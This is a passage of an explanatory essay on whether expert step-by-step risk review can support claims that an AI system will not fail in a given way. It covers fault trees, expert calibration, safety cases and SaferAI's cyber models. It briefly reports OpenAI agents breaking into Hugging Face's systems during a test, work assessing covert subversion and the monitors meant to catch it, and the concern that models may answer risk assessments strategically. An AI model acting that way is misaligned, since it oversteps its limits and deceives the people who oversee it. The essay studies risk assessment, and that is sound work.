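# Whether expert step-by-step review can validate claims that a complex AI system will not fail in a given way

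## The claim, the method and what "validate" can mean

In expert step-by-step review, specialists assess whether a complex system is likely to fail in a particular way. They write out the chain of events that the failure would need, judge how likely each event is, and combine their judgements into an estimate for the whole chain. Engineers have used this method since at least the American reactor study WASH-1400 of 1975, and they call its numerical form probabilistic risk assessment. Developers of advanced AI have begun to use the method because they increasingly have to argue that a system will not do something, such as escape from its test environment or work against the people who run it.

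### What a non-failure claim has to state

A non-failure claim is a claim that a given system, in a stated setting and period, will not fail in a named way, or will do so with no more than a stated probability. An example is "The chance that this database agent, with its present permissions, destroys this company's records during 2027 is at most 1%." "Our database agent is safe" is not a non-failure claim, because it specifies no failure, setting or period. The period matters because almost any failure becomes likely if a system runs for long enough.

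Developers of general-purpose AI most often leave out the setting. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) complained that most assessors audited a model's general properties without asking where people would use it. If the applications are unlimited, so are the risks, and the assessment becomes intractable. She proposes adopting the "operational design domain" used for self-driving cars, which describes the specific conditions in which the designers expect the system to behave properly.

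The claim also needs to define the failure carefully. Khlaaf adopts the standard engineering definition, under which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function or stay within specified limits. But she also insists that safety concerns harm to the system's surroundings, and a system can do harm while meeting its specification. For example, an agent that wipes a company's records has failed by the standard definition if it misread an instruction, but not if a tired administrator told it to wipe them. The company loses its records in both cases, so a claim meant to cover both has to be about the loss itself.

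Real claims are often less precise than this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, agreed in November 2026 to assess. They are that training did not encourage subversion (covertly working against the developer's intentions), that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. In this short form, none of the four includes a probability. The third covers a specific setting and a past period, so a complete set of records could in principle settle it. The fourth leaves open how often a monitor would have to succeed.

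A single example, such as the agent deleting a live table, is enough to show that a system can fail. A non-failure claim is harder to support because it covers everything the system will meet in the period, including situations that nobody has tried. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the agent destroys records at most once in 10,000 risky instructions, a developer would need about 30,000 such instructions in a row without a loss, because (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 is roughly 0.05. Those instructions would also have to resemble the ones that the agent will get in use.

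That last condition is hard to meet with AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that how a system behaves in the laboratory gives little certainty about how it will behave elsewhere, and that developers have no blueprint to reason from, because training fits the system's inner workings to data. Developers who can neither test enough nor derive the answer from the design have to rely on judgement, and step-by-step review is meant to make that judgement more rigorous.

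### The method, on an invented example

Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its database and wants to know the chance that the agent will destroy the company's records. The case and its numbers are invented.

The reviewers first write a failure sequence, an ordered list of steps that must all happen for the failure to occur (some authors call it a "risk pathway" or "scenario"). The sequence here has four steps. The agent misreads a risky instruction, such as a request to clear out old test data. It has permission to delete at that moment. An automatic checker that screens the agent's commands lets the delete command through. Then the backup fails when staff try to restore the data.

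The company then assembles a panel, which might include a database engineer, a security specialist and someone who has tested the model. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and recording such people's judgements as estimates with stated uncertainty. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend one version, the Delphi technique, in which experts can give their forecasts remotely and anonymously.

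Each expert then rates how likely each step is, given that the earlier steps have happened. The panel therefore estimates how often backups fail when the agent has already misread an instruction, had the power to delete and got past the checker, rather than how often backups fail in general.

| Step | Rating, given the steps before it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads a risky instruction | 0.1 | 0.1 |
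| Agent holds permission to delete | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Automatic checker passes the command | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Backup fails | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

Aggregation combines the ratings into one figure. For a single sequence, it uses the ordinary rule for joint probabilities: P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C). The result is 1 in 10,000 per risky instruction. If the agent gets 1,000 such instructions a year and their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one loss in the year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 9.5%.

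A rating can also be a word or a point on a scale. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks in categories of likelihood and impact. Categories are easier for a panel to agree on, but the panel cannot multiply two ratings of "unlikely" to get a combined probability.

Finally, the company compares the result with a limit. If it will accept a 1% chance of loss a year, this agent's risk is almost ten times too high. A tenfold cut in any one of the four ratings would be enough, and permissions are probably the easiest to change. Touzet and colleagues want society to set such limits in advance, so that regulators can compare the developer's estimate with them. Limits used in practice can be much vaguer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company holds back a model with "High"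 dangerous capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group of its leaders recommends which safeguards would achieve that, but the framework gives no number that a panel's estimate must meet. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026).

Most reviews must cover many sequences, and engineers track them with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a triggering event, here the arrival of a risky instruction, and branches at each step according to whether the step happens. Each path is one possible history, and the four-step sequence is the path on which everything goes wrong. A fault tree starts from the failure and works backwards to its possible causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must all be present, and an "or" gate joins causes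 that are each enough alone. For example, the company could also lose its records because a thief steals the agent's password, and an "or" gate would add that cause to the fault tree.

Koessler and Schuett suspect that these trees alone are too simple for catastrophic risks from AI, which combine technical faults with economic and political events. Khlaaf's more fundamental objection is that engineers developed fault trees for hardware, whose parts break at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails systematically. A design flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions return, until somebody changes the design. So the 0.1 in the first row of the table is unlike the failure rate of a pump. The agent may always misread one phrasing and never misread another. The 0.1 would then reflect the mix of phrasings that the company's staff use and the panel's ignorance of which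 ones are dangerous. If the company hires new staff, the number may no longer apply.

### Safety cases, and why the question is current

An estimate like this is often used as evidence in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with posing no unacceptable risk, so some risk can remain. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step, a premise or a piece of evidence in the argument. Touzet and colleagues warn against treating the safety case as a substitute for the work it is based on. People writing a safety case set out to argue for a conclusion, which does not oblige them to search for every way the system could fail or to estimate how likely each failure is.

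OpenAI took up safety cases after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 28 September the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company conceded that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

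Bu Shuqing (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of the guidelines, describes how the review should run. A member of another team writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond to it. Senior leaders then read the case, and any of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

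On 18 November OpenAI described a wider arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now goes from research in sealed environments to use by OpenAI's employees and then to release, and it needs a safety review before each move. The company's internal advisory group "may" examine the resulting decisions, overseen by a board committee. Two days earlier, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI had named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised in September.

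Other developers face the same demand. Google DeepMind has published a safety case and Anthropic publishes risk reports, and outsiders have reviewed both. Touzet and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to model systemic risks. By December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing that every company prove its safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They left open who would enforce this, as InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

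### Three meanings of "validate"

When a developer says experts have validated a claim that a system will not fail in a given way, the developer could mean any of three things, with very different levels of assurance.

The most ambitious meaning of "validate" is that the experts have established that the agent will not destroy the records. Multiplying ratings cannot establish this, because the product of four numbers above zero is always above zero. It takes an argument that rules the failure out, such as a proof that the agent's account cannot delete anything or gain permission to do so. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine guarantees of this sort, for events considered intolerable, with probabilities for everything else. They doubt that anyone can give strong guarantees for today's AI models, because the models'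 workings are too opaque.

A more modest meaning is that the experts have put a trustworthy upper limit on the probability. The 9.5% in the example is only a best estimate, and the true value could be well above it. If the right value for each of the four steps were double the panel's rating, the chance per instruction would be 16 times higher and the chance of a loss within the year would be about 80%. To turn the estimate into a limit, the panel has to add an error margin, a range in which it says the true value lies, and there has to be some reason to believe that range. The obvious reason would be that the experts are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches the results, so that about 90% of the things they call 90% likely happen.

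"Validate" can also mean that experts have looked for faults in the argument and the developer has dealt with what they found. Suppose a reviewer notices that the backup runs under the same account as the agent. Whenever the agent has permission to delete the records, it can also delete the backup. The shared account is a common cause, a single condition that makes several steps likely at once, and the 0.2 for the backup is clearly too low if the panel overlooked it. The company now knows what to repair, even though the reviewer has not measured anything. OpenAI's dissent report is a tool for this kind of review. The weakness of such a review is that finding no faults may mean either that the argument is sound or that the reviewers had too little time.

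### What the method takes for granted

Expert review can find faults even if the panel's numbers are rough, but the panel's figure can support an upper limit on the probability of failure only if six premises hold.

1. The ratings are accurate. When the panel gives the checker a 0.1, the checker really does pass about one in ten of the destructive commands that reach it.
2. The panel has listed every failure sequence that matters. Any sequence that it leaves out, such as the stolen password, enters the total as a zero.
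3. The panel combines the ratings correctly, across the steps of a sequence, across different sequences and across experts who disagree.
4. The statistical models behind the ratings hold. If the 0.1 comes from a trial on 500 commands, next year's commands have to resemble those 500.
5. The assumed margins hold. A safety margin is the distance that engineers deliberately keep between the measured or permitted state of a system and the state in which it becomes dangerous. If the company keeps its backups for 30 days and expects staff to notice a loss within ten, it is relying on a margin of 20 days that somebody had to assume.
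6. The argument as a whole is sound, with no slip in the logic, the arithmetic or the picture of the system that would void the result.

An inaccurate rating throws the estimate off by some factor, and a cautious panel can allow for that by widening its range. A missing sequence or a broken argument is harder to allow for, because the panel can't tell from its own figures how large the error is.

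## How experts rate a single step, and how accurate they are

The database panel gave its four ratings as plain probabilities, but it could have used words, a scale or a range. The format affects how much of its own disagreement the panel can see, and whether anyone can later show that a rating was wrong.

### From words to ranges

Words such as "very low" or "unlikely" are the easiest ratings to give, but people mean very different things by them. In 1951 American intelligence officials agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, afterwards asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Suppose two experts call each of the four steps in the database sequence "unlikely", but one means 0.2 and the other 0.02. Their ratings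 match, but their probabilities for the whole sequence differ by a factor of 10,000.

A rating expressed in words is also hard to prove wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that almost nothing could refute a forecast of "significantly" more damage from cyberattacks. But a forecast of ten times more damage would need review if losses stayed flat the next year.

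Defining the levels of a rating scale makes the ratings less vague. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to rate severity from 1 to 5 and attached thresholds to the levels. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The top level also covered harms that can't be counted, such as authoritarian lock-in, which the researchers concede might be as severe as 100 million deaths. Likelihood scales have a similar weakness. If "unlikely" means anything from 1% to 10%, two experts can both choose it even though their estimates differ tenfold.

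A probability avoids both problems, but it doesn't show how much the expert knows. An engineer who has watched the checker handle 500 destructive commands and a consultant who has only read its manual might both say 0.1. In more careful procedures, experts therefore give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The engineer might give 0.07 to 0.13 with 95% confidence, and the consultant 0.01 to 0.5 with 80%. These ranges show how unsure each expert is about the checker's true rate, which a reader needs to know to judge the 0.1.

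### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi technique, which Koessler and Schuett recommended to AI companies, works in rounds. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers circulate the answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to contradict a famous one. Saeri and colleagues explain that exchanging reasons also clears up disagreements caused only by misread definitions. For example, one member of the database panel might have rated the backup at 0.5 because she thought a restore taking more than an hour counted as a failure. She can correct her rating after reading the other experts' reasons.

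Delphi can't correct an error that all the experts share. If they have all relied on the same overly favorable test report about the checker, further rounds will only make their estimates converge on a wrong number.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi in which experts make their own estimates, discuss them openly as a group, and then estimate again in private. The organisers combine the second set of estimates. For each quantity, the experts give the best guess, bounds and confidence described above. Murray and colleagues chose this format because it is meant to reduce overconfidence, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow.

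### Testing the raters

In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa asked business students for ranges wide enough to miss the true value only 2% of the time. The students' ranges missed it roughly 40% of the time, and still missed it about 20% of the time after feedback. The students were guessing at general facts, so specialists might do better in their own field.

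Roger Cooke, a risk analyst at Delft, built a procedure that tests how accurate each expert is. In his "classical model", experts answer the questions of interest and calibration questions from the same field, to which the analysts know the answers or soon will. In one application, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts estimated future price changes, and only the analysts had the answers to the calibration questions. Experts typically give three values for each quantity. In *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, these were the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so the true value should fall between the outer two 90% of the time.

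The model then gives each expert two scores. The calibration score, which Cooke now prefers to call statistical accuracy, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. In a simplified version with ten questions and 90% ranges, a perfectly calibrated expert misses at least two answers 26% of the time, at least four about 1.3% of the time, and at least seven about once in 110,000 attempts. An expert who misses seven almost certainly gives ranges that are too narrow. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could always be right by giving the useless answer "between 0 and 1" for every probability. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

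According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), analysts have used the procedure to support high-stakes decisions throughout the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and to inform work on civil aviation safety and the earthquake resistance of critical utilities.

The best evidence about specialists is their scores, which are poor. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) looked at 33 professional studies that used the model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Within a study, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, according to Colson and Cooke (2017) in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. The ratio is so large because the probabilities above fall quickly as the misses add up. In seven of the 33 studies, even the best expert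 failed the usual 5% test.

The database panel's credentials are therefore a weak reason to trust its ranges. If the experts' 90% ranges contained the true value 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all four ranges would be right about two times in three. If they did so only 60% of the time, all four would be right about one time in eight.

### Do good scores carry over?

Cooke's remedy is to give more weight to the experts who score well. Whether this helps depends on how those experts do on questions that were not used to choose them, and the early studies did not test this. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts that the weighted panels beat a plain average of the experts in 44 of 45 studies, but the panels were scored with the model's own formula and on the same questions that had set the weights.

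Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, proposed a fairer test. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked how well the panel predicted the missing answer. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies, where weighting did clearly better, and then to 40, where they found no significant difference.

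Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. In their example, one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. The coin lands heads and tails equally often, so both experts deserve the same weight and the panel's forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert looks four times better than the second, and the panel's forecast for heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests the panel on the removed tail, to which it now gives only a 32% chance. Removing a head shifts the forecast equally far in the other direction. Across ten tosses, the test makes the weighted panel look about 100 times worse than it is.

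In their own test, they hold back a fifth of the questions. With ten questions, for example, they set the weights on eight, test them on the other two, and average the results over all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Weighting beat the plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times.

That is decent evidence that skill carries over from some questions to others like them. But the weighted panels beat the plain average because their ranges were tighter. On the held-back questions, their information score was about twice as high as the plain average's, but their accuracy score was only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of accuracy small, since scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands. That trade is probably good for a forecaster who wants a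 useful range. A developer stating an upper limit on the chance of a disaster has less use for a tight range and more to lose if the truth lies outside it, so the plain average may be safer. The results also varied between studies, and in one, called San Diego, the weighted panel did worse however many questions the analysts used to set the weights.

Cooke invented the model he is testing here, so his results call for some caution. Researchers also dispute whether ten or so questions can measure calibration at all. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. The simplified test above also suggests that ten questions are too few. If an analyst rejects anyone who misses four or more of ten, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth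 only 80% of the time will still pass about seven times in eight, so the test mainly catches terrible experts. It is weaker still if the questions overlap, because an expert who misjudges one underlying trend will then miss several answers at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this overlap.

None of these tests measures accuracy on the questions that the experts were hired to answer. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts rarely observe the true answers to those questions, which is why they need experts. The weighted panels have shown skill on held-back questions of the same kind, asked at the same time.

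Step-by-step review has an advantage here, because the steps may be common even if the whole failure has never happened. Companies restore backups every day, so an analyst can ask the database panel how often last year's restores failed and score the answers. But the panel has to rate how likely the restore is to fail given the earlier steps. Ordinary restore failures are a good guide to this if the agent deletes the records by mistake, but not if it is working against the company, since it might damage the backup first and there may be no past cases to ask about.

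### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, made one of the first systematic attempts to apply such ratings to AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to the yearly damage from cyberattacks. The steps in its sequences are taken by an attacker, so each successful step brings the harm closer.

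They began by combining types of attacker, target and attack into hundreds of scenarios, then cut these to nine by dropping duplicates and unrealistic cases and preferring attacks that were already common. The nine range from amateurs sending phishing emails, through criminal gangs holding companies' data to ransom, to espionage by the most capable states.

The expected yearly damage in each scenario is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. In an invented example, 50 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, so the expected damage is $4 million a year. If AI raises the attempts per attacker to 30 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $9 million.

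The team estimated the probability of success using steps drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. A tactic counted as a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. The team then used incident data and published statistics to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, and a specialist reviewed each of the nine models.

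To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test is a good idea, and any company could copy it, but with one reviewer and three alterations, it shows only that this person was paying attention. Spotting an altered probability is also easier than estimating one accurately.

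The next task was to estimate the effect of AI. The team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate an AI model's ability. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and chose about five as markers of rising ability. For each marker, experts imagined an AI model that reliably solves tasks up to that difficulty and nothing harder. They then estimated how likely a criminal gang with full use of that model would be to get through this step. These estimates form a curve that anyone can use to find the probability for a new model from its benchmark score.

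Nine cybersecurity experts answered such questions under the IDEA protocol, after simple calibration exercises and with experienced forecasters probing their reasoning. A single scenario took up to a month of part-time work. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model play five invented specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the ratings. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the yearly damage. Many runs together gave a distribution of possible damage. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI.

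The experts on the human panel disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates spread further apart as the marker tasks got harder. So they agreed least about the most capable AI models, which are the ones a developer most needs to make claims about. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post presenting the work on the forum LessWrong, compares it to the reactor study WASH-1400 and says that the first version won't yield perfect estimates.

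### When the benchmark has little to do with the step

Experts may learn little about a step from a benchmark task. Phishing, for example, depends on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. An expert rating a phishing step has to guess how persuasive an AI model is from the hardest hacking puzzle it can solve.

Murray and colleagues accept this as a limitation. They found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, and most of the cyber benchmarks they examined failed their other requirements, often because the questions were multiple-choice. They argue that AI abilities tend to rise together, so they told the experts to infer a model's wider abilities from the marker task rather than dwell on the particular skill it tests. This is reasonable as a rough guide, because a model that solves very hard puzzles is probably better at most things than one that fails at easy ones. But the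 experts then have to guess both what the score implies about a model's other abilities and how much those abilities would help an attacker. The language model's estimates were lower than the humans' partly because it rated success at competition puzzles as unlikely to help much in real attacks.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* questioned the whole exercise. He would instead tell cybersecurity experts everything known about an AI model and ask them directly for the yearly risk. His example was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose benchmark scores he thought were a poor guide to its potential impact.

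Murray and colleagues had already conceded part of this. An expert who judges whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how such attacks go. A list of smaller questions will miss some routes, and each expert may picture a different route. But splitting the question also helps show which step the experts disagree about and which one a defence should target. For example, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* breaks down the risk of data-destroying worms and identifies a single main bottleneck, the development of rare exploits that spread without any action by the user. A direct estimate of yearly damage would not have revealed that. The commenter may well be right about which method gives the better total, but neither side has a record of outcomes that would settle the question.

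### Rating whole risks

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts direct questions about 24 broad kinds of AI risk over three Delphi rounds. Each expert rated only the risks in which they had expertise, giving a probability for each level of harm over the following five years. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For "dangerous capabilities", the average was 21.5%.

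The 95% confidence interval for that average is 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes only how precisely the study measured the average opinion of such experts, not the range in which the true risk probably lies. The researchers say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Two experts who both answered 20% may have had different disasters in mind, one a pandemic and the other a financial crash.

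When the experts assumed "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to about 12%. Unlike step ratings, this average doesn't show which safeguard accounted for the drop or which step it blocked, and different experts may have imagined different policies. Such a survey can help a government decide which risks to look at first, but it can't support a claim about one particular system, because the experts weren't asked about one.

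The answers also depend heavily on how the harm is defined, and perhaps on who gives them. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap to a stricter definition, since one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. But the tournaments also asked different people, so it is unclear whose ratings a developer should use.

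### Who counts as an expert

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a workshop where 22 specialists discussed that question. Murray and several colleagues co-wrote the report, so it is not an outside check on SaferAI.

The participants thought specialists in the relevant field give the most valid ratings, provided they also understand AI. Few people have both kinds of knowledge. A microbiologist may know exactly why amateurs fail to grow a virus but have little idea what those amateurs could learn from the latest AI model. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage of such experts to ease as knowledge of AI spreads.

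Skilled general forecasters could fill part of the gap because, unlike most specialists, they have a record of accuracy on questions with known outcomes. But those questions are usually about politics or the economy, and the workshop did not settle whether the skill extends to one technical step in a cyberattack. Cooke's model also assumes that accuracy on one set of questions carries over to another, but the two sets are closer in subject.

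Language models are the cheapest substitute for human experts and the most doubtful. Some participants objected that nobody had shown them to be accurate, while others wanted to try them because human experts are scarce and expensive. In SaferAI's tests, a language model's probabilities for attack steps were close to the human panel's, and it gave similar answers whichever of the two benchmarks it started from. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the ratings are right. In another SaferAI comparison, the model's estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, but the groups differed from each other, so agreement with humans is a loose standard. The model also gave narrower ranges than the human experts, especially for highly capable AI, which is a bad sign because human experts' ranges are often too narrow already.

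Asking a language model how dangerous language models are is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognise when they are taking part in a risk assessment, and that their answers could then become biased or even strategic. This would be worse than an ordinary expert's mistake because it could push every rating in the same direction. They recommend combining language models' estimates with human oversight, partly because policymakers may not accept a machine's judgement even when it is accurate.

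All three kinds of rater need questions whose answers will become known. Murray and colleagues propose drawing some from experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. Raters would record their predictions before the results came in. Comparing the two would show whose ratings of individual steps deserve any trust, though it would not test a forecast of catastrophe. At present, developers mostly have to choose their experts without knowing whose ratings to trust.

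## Whether every way of failing has been listed

Suppose the database company restricts the agent's permissions, and the panel cuts its rating for that step from 0.05 to 0.005. The yearly chance of losing the records through the four-step sequence falls from about 9.5% to about 1%, which meets the company's limit. But that figure leaves out the thief who steals the agent's password and wipes the records. If the chance of such a theft is 2% a year, the real risk is about 3%.

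A low total shows that a system is safe only if the sequences missing from the list would add little to the total. Careful rating doesn't support this assumption, because the panel could rate all four steps perfectly and still know nothing about the password. Ratings can also be too high or too low, so their errors can partly cancel out, but leaving out a sequence can only make the total too low.

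The premise that every way of failing has been listed matters more as the listed risks shrink. Theft made up about a sixth of the total risk before the company restricted the permissions, and two-thirds afterwards. A developer who puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million needs the risks missing from its list to add up to less than that. AI developers already depend on such lists. Anthropic has claimed that its threat modelling is sufficient, and outside reviewers found counter-examples to Google DeepMind's safety case.

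### The car that won't start

The panel could add a row called "anything else" and rate that too. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how well people judge such a row, using fault trees for a car that fails to start.

In an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), college students divided 100 cases of a car failing to start among the branches of a fault tree. One group's tree had six named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and mischief) and a seventh branch for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the six named causes. The instructions warned all the students that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

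A student who noticed that causes were missing would have added their share to "other". The researchers used the answers of people who saw the full tree to calculate how large "other" should have been.

| Who judged which tree | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had | Part of the missing share noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 7.8% | | |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
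| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 6.0% | | |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The students mostly spread the missing share over the causes still shown. They did not realize how much was missing even when the battery, the most common cause on the full tree, had been removed.

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students to what was missing. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics noticed about two-fifths of the missing share, while students given the same tree noticed only a sixth. But the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members, and the share they assigned to "other" was still less than half what it should have been.

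In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely. Leaving dangers off a list can therefore make the whole system look safer.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people assign so little probability to the "other" branch. People may struggle to think of causes that aren't listed, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The results supported the first two explanations but not the third. Uncertainty about branches is less worrying for a safety estimate, because a mechanic who counts a corroded starter cable under "battery" still includes it in the total.

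The experiment also tested people on a list that somebody else had written. A panel that draws up its own list might do better because it has to search its memory, but reviewers who receive a developer's finished list are in the same position as the mechanics.

### Two hospital teams, one process

If listing were reliable, two competent teams studying the same process would produce much the same list. Nada Shebl, a pharmacy researcher in London, tested this with failure mode and effects analysis, which hospitals borrowed from aerospace and car manufacturing. A team maps a process, lists what could go wrong at each point, and scores each failure for severity, probability and how easily staff would detect it. The product of the three scores, called the "risk priority number", is meant to show what to fix first. The team lists single failures rather than sequences, but a panel would need those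 failures to build its sequences.

Shebl's *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010) reports a study in which two teams of hospital staff analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage a patient's kidneys or hearing. Both teams included senior doctors, nurses and pharmacists, worked under the same leader and rules, and reached decisions by consensus. They mapped the process in much the same way. Each team then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, so each missed 33 that the other found.

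The two teams also disagreed about which failures mattered, and their top fives had no failures in common. One team's highest risk priority number was 168, which it gave to three failures, while the other team gave 34 failures a score of 168 or more. For the 17 failures that both teams listed, the other team's scores added up to almost four times the first team's.

Shebl suspects that the mix of people on each team explains some of this. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate stage of the process, and the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews. People seem to list the failures they meet in their own work.

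Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the lists with the hospitals' incident reports. Staff had reported 22 relevant incidents over three years, and 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were doses that patients never received, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. One team had given some of its highest scores to late and delayed doses but had not listed missed doses.

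The teams' ratings didn't correlate significantly with the reports either. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. But hospital staff don't report every mistake, so the teams' higher frequencies could be nearer the truth. The teams also scored the harm that a failure might do, while staff recorded the harm it had done. Both points weaken this evidence against the teams. Under-reporting can't explain, though, why neither team had listed the missed doses, which did happen.

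### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The hospital teams could have listed "dose omitted" if somebody had thought of it. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, raised the deeper objection that some accidents don't take the form of a list of failures.

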